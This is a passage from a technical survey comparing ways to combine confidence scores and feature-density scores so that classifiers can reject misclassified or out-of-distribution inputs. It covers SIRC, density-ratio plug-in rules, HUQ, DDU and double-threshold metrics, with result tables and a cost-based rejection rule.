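When SIRC used entropy instead of one minus MSP, and the residual as the feature score, its AUROC on OOD images was 0.934, and its AUROC on ID mistakes was less than 0.002 below that of entropy alone. By the same weighting as before, this version overtakes MSP once about 4% of the stream is OOD. SIRC also loses little when the feature score is bad. On colonoscopy frames, the residual did worse than guessing. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, ViM, which adds the residual to the energy, accepted about 30 percentage points more of these frames than energy alone, while SIRC accepted less than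 one point more than entropy alone.

Because the factors are multiplied, a very small first factor can keep an OOD image's score low even when $v$ is large. If the network gives the image an MSP of 0.999999, the first factor is one in a million, and $v$ would have to exceed 15 for the image to score 0.2.

### Adding an estimated density ratio

Narasimhan and colleagues object that the best rule for a mixed stream adds the error probability and a multiple of the density ratio, so a product like SIRC's is in general suboptimal. Their plug-in rule puts estimates into the sum:

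$$s(x) = (1-\text{MSP}(x)) + w\,\hat\rho(x)$$

where $\hat\rho$ estimates the density ratio and $w$ is the weight that the best rule gives it. A large $\hat\rho$ is now enough for rejection, however confident the network is. They also prove that the rule's extra cost over the best rule is bounded by the errors in the two estimates.

The guarantee is only as useful as $\hat\rho$, and a feature score computed from ID data is not really a density ratio. In the tests, half the images were OOD, and accepting an OOD image was penalized three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified ID image. The table gives the area under the combined-risk curve for an ImageNet network, where lower is better. SIRC and the plug-in rule both use the residual.

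| OOD images | MSP | SIRC | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in rule was the best of the three methods on five of the eight OOD datasets and the worst on the other three. When its feature score was the sum of absolute features instead of the residual, it did worse than MSP on all eight, although the same version had beaten MSP on every OOD dataset with a CIFAR-100 network. Because the plug-in rule adds its scores together, it gains more than SIRC from a good feature score and loses more from a bad one.

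A second version learns the density ratio from unlabelled deployment data plus some inputs known to be ID. It had the lowest area on five of seven datasets when the deployment data contained OOD images from the same source as the test, even when they made up 10% of that data. When the OOD images came from a different source than the test, the version without OOD data often did better.

### Combining ranks

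Adding scores is awkward when one runs from 0 to 1 and the other into the hundreds. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, replace both scores with ranks in a reference dataset. Their hybrid, HUQ, uses one minus MSP for doubt about the label and a feature score such as Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliarity:

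- If the distance is small and the label is not extremely doubtful, the score is the text's doubt rank among the familiar texts only.
- If the distance is small but the label is extremely doubtful, the score is its doubt rank among all texts.
- If the distance is larger, the score is a weighted average of its doubt rank and its distance rank among all texts.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reference texts count as familiar. A familiar text with ordinary doubt can then score at most about 200. An unfamiliar text that ranks 900th by distance and 300th by doubt scores 600 when the two ranks are weighted equally. HUQ keeps the doubt rank for unfamiliar texts because a classifier can still label many of them correctly.

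Vazhentsev and colleagues tested two language models on eight ambiguous tasks, such as detecting toxic posts. HUQ beat both MSP and Mahalanobis distance on six of the eight with each model, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. On a set of newsgroup posts, the area under one model's risk-coverage curve (lower is better, and the numbers are large because the area is a running total here) was 433 for MSP, 436 for Mahalanobis distance and 383 for HUQ. On Amazon reviews, it was 3,529 for MSP, 4,693 for Mahalanobis distance and 3,551 for HUQ, so HUQ was only slightly worse than MSP and much better than Mahalanobis distance.

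These tests did not include texts from new classes, so they show little about streams that mix known and new classes. The gains also tended to be smallest where the test texts differed most from the training texts, which is discouraging for a method meant to handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Keeping the scores apart

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps the two scores separate. The method, DDU, trains one network with a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. This limit, together with the shortcut connections of a ResNet, helps keep different inputs from ending up with the same features. DDU then fits a Gaussian to each class's features. It uses the total density under these Gaussians to measure epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

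A user checks the density first. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and its softmax probabilities are unreliable. If the density is high, the entropy of those probabilities distinguishes clear inputs from ambiguous ones.

Using two models lets each fit its own target. A softmax layer fits the probability of the label given the features, while a density model fits the distribution of the features themselves. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one Gaussian per class may be unable to fit both optimally. To show why both scores are needed, they use a set of handwritten digits with ambiguous ones added, and pictures of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took almost any value on clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

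With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, density had an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for softmax entropy. On ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50, density reached only 0.59, and entropy was no better than guessing.

Vazhentsev and colleagues note that Mukhoti and colleagues report no results for selective prediction. A user who wants to abstain must decide how to combine softmax entropy and density. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses softmax entropy alone for selective prediction because its implementation of DDU has no total score by default. On a mixed stream, that default would ignore the density.

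### Two thresholds on six photographs

The simplest way to use two scores is to accept an input only if it passes a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues propose this rule in their 2026 paper on misclassifications and outliers. Suppose a classifier that knows cats, dogs and frogs receives six photographs:

| Photograph | Outcome | One minus MSP | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | right | 0.02 | 1.0 |
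| Cat in odd light | right | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Blurred dog | right | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Frog labelled cat | wrong | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| House number labelled frog | OOD | 0.03 | 6.0 |
| Fox labelled dog | OOD | 0.15 | 2.0 |

A limit of 0.3 on one minus MSP rejects the misclassified frog but accepts the house number, and a limit of 3 on the distance does the reverse. With both limits, the system rejects both inputs and keeps all three correct predictions. It still accepts the fox, which resembles a dog closely enough to pass both tests.

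Li, Sha and colleagues measure such a rule by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that are accepted and correctly labelled. Either threshold alone accepts five photographs, three of them correctly labelled, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Using both thresholds raises precision to 3/4 and F1 to 0.75. No threshold on one score alone gives an F1 above 0.67. The DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds, which is 0.75 here.

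Their other metric, DS-AURC, extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of ID inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are either OOD or misclassified. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

Adding the doubt (one minus MSP) to a tenth of the distance gives 0.57 for the frog, 0.63 for the house number and at most 0.40 for the other photographs. A limit of 0.5 on this sum therefore accepts the same four photographs as the two separate limits. The best rule in theory is also a limit on a sum, although Li, Sha and colleagues argue that a single number can hardly do the joint task. The single limit and the two separate limits differ on borderline inputs. For example, an input with a doubt of 0.28 and a distance of 2.8 passes both separate limits, but its sum of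 0.56 is over the single limit.

### How much does the second score add?

Li, Sha and colleagues compared single scores with pairs of scores on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18, and on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. This table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs, both multiplied by 1,000. Values can be compared only within a column, because they also depend on how many OOD images each test contains.

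| Scores | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| MSP and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

Used alone, energy beats MSP only on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, and it is much worse than MSP on ImageNet. Adding a second score to MSP clearly helps on far-OOD images, where the best pair in the table lowers the area by 13% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet. On near-OOD images the reductions are 2% and 6%. The plug-in rule and SIRC, tested as single scores, are within a few per cent of MSP on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet, so the large gains that Narasimhan and colleagues reported did not appear on these networks.

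The small gain on near-OOD images may partly reflect weak features. With DINOv3, a newer and much stronger vision transformer, adding ReAct to MSP lowered the near-OOD area on ImageNet from 168 to 146. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the logits. Better training can also help. On CIFAR-100, the SURE+ training recipe, which combines stronger image augmentation with weight averaging, lowered MSP's near-OOD area from 202 to 173 without a second score. With the ordinary network, no second score brought the area close to 173.

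### Thresholds chosen in advance

A more basic problem with these comparisons is that DS-F1 uses the best pair of thresholds found on the test data itself. A single-score rule is a two-score rule whose other threshold accepts everything, so adding a score can't lower DS-F1, even if the new score is random noise. Li, Sha and colleagues present this as a guarantee, which is mathematically correct, but a deployed system's thresholds have to be set without the test data. DS-AURC favors two scores even more, because it can use a different pair of thresholds at every level of coverage. Even pairing MSP with itself lowered the area slightly on CIFAR-100, from 202.6 to 202.4 for near-OOD images.

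They did run one fairer test. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. These are the F1 scores, times 100:

| Thresholds chosen on | MSP | ReAct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

When thresholds are fixed in advance, the pair still performs best, which this time was not guaranteed. But its lead over MSP shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.6, and its lead over ReAct from 1.6 to 1.1. The choice of thresholds mattered more than the second score, since choosing them on validation data instead of test data lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points. The validation data gave a minimum MSP of 0.927, while the best value on the test data was 0.371. A lead of about one point, from one kind of network and one change of OOD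 data, is weak evidence that two scores are better in general.

One of their supplementary tables also contains an apparent inconsistency. Accepting an input only if it passes both thresholds should give the same result whichever score is called the OOD score, but with MSP and ReAct, swapping the roles changes the far-OOD area from 331 to 368. The program may have searched too narrow a range of thresholds for some scores. Until someone resolves this, small differences between pairs of scores are weak evidence that one pair is better.

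### What happens to a rejected input?

Systems that send unfamiliar inputs to a specialist and ambiguous ones to an ordinary reviewer need separate scores, because the sum in the photograph example is nearly the same for the frog and the house number, but for different reasons. Checking density or distance first, as DDU does, suits these systems. The usual OOD test, which treats all ID inputs as negatives, is also the right one for them, since sending a misclassified but familiar photograph to the specialist would waste the specialist's time.

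For a system that only abstains, one combined score is enough. The failure-probability rule given earlier for a mixed stream treats all failures as equally costly. If rejecting an input costs $c_r$, accepting an ID mistake $c_e$ and accepting an OOD input $c_o$, the system should reject when

$$c_e\, r(x) + (c_o - c_r)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} > c_r$$

where $r(x)$ is again the probability of error for an ID input and $\pi$ the OOD share. Suppose a rejection costs 1 and an accepted ID mistake costs 10. The system should then reject a plainly familiar input when its error probability exceeds 0.1, whatever the OOD share. For an input whose label would be certain if it were ID, the limit is on the density ratio:

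| OOD share of the stream | Cost of accepting an OOD input | Reject if the density ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 |

The limit on unfamiliarity should be stricter when OOD inputs are more common or more harmful to accept, and the limit on doubt should be stricter when ID mistakes are more harmful. If ID mistakes are the main concern and OOD inputs are rare, MSP alone is a reasonable choice, and SIRC is a cautious next step as the OOD share grows. Developers seldom know that share, and real feature scores are not density ratios, so in practice developers set the limits on validation data mixed with several kinds of stand-in OOD inputs. If reviewers can handle only a fixed share of the stream, such as 10%, and the OOD share rises, developers may have to loosen both limits to keep the review queue from overflowing.

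Uncertainty about an input's label can be a poor criterion for choosing what to label next, because labelling an ambiguous input may improve the network little. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by selecting digits to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting digits with low feature density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selecting those with high softmax entropy never gave more than about 50%. When the pool contained only clear digits, both methods reached 90%, but entropy required 245 labels and density 160.
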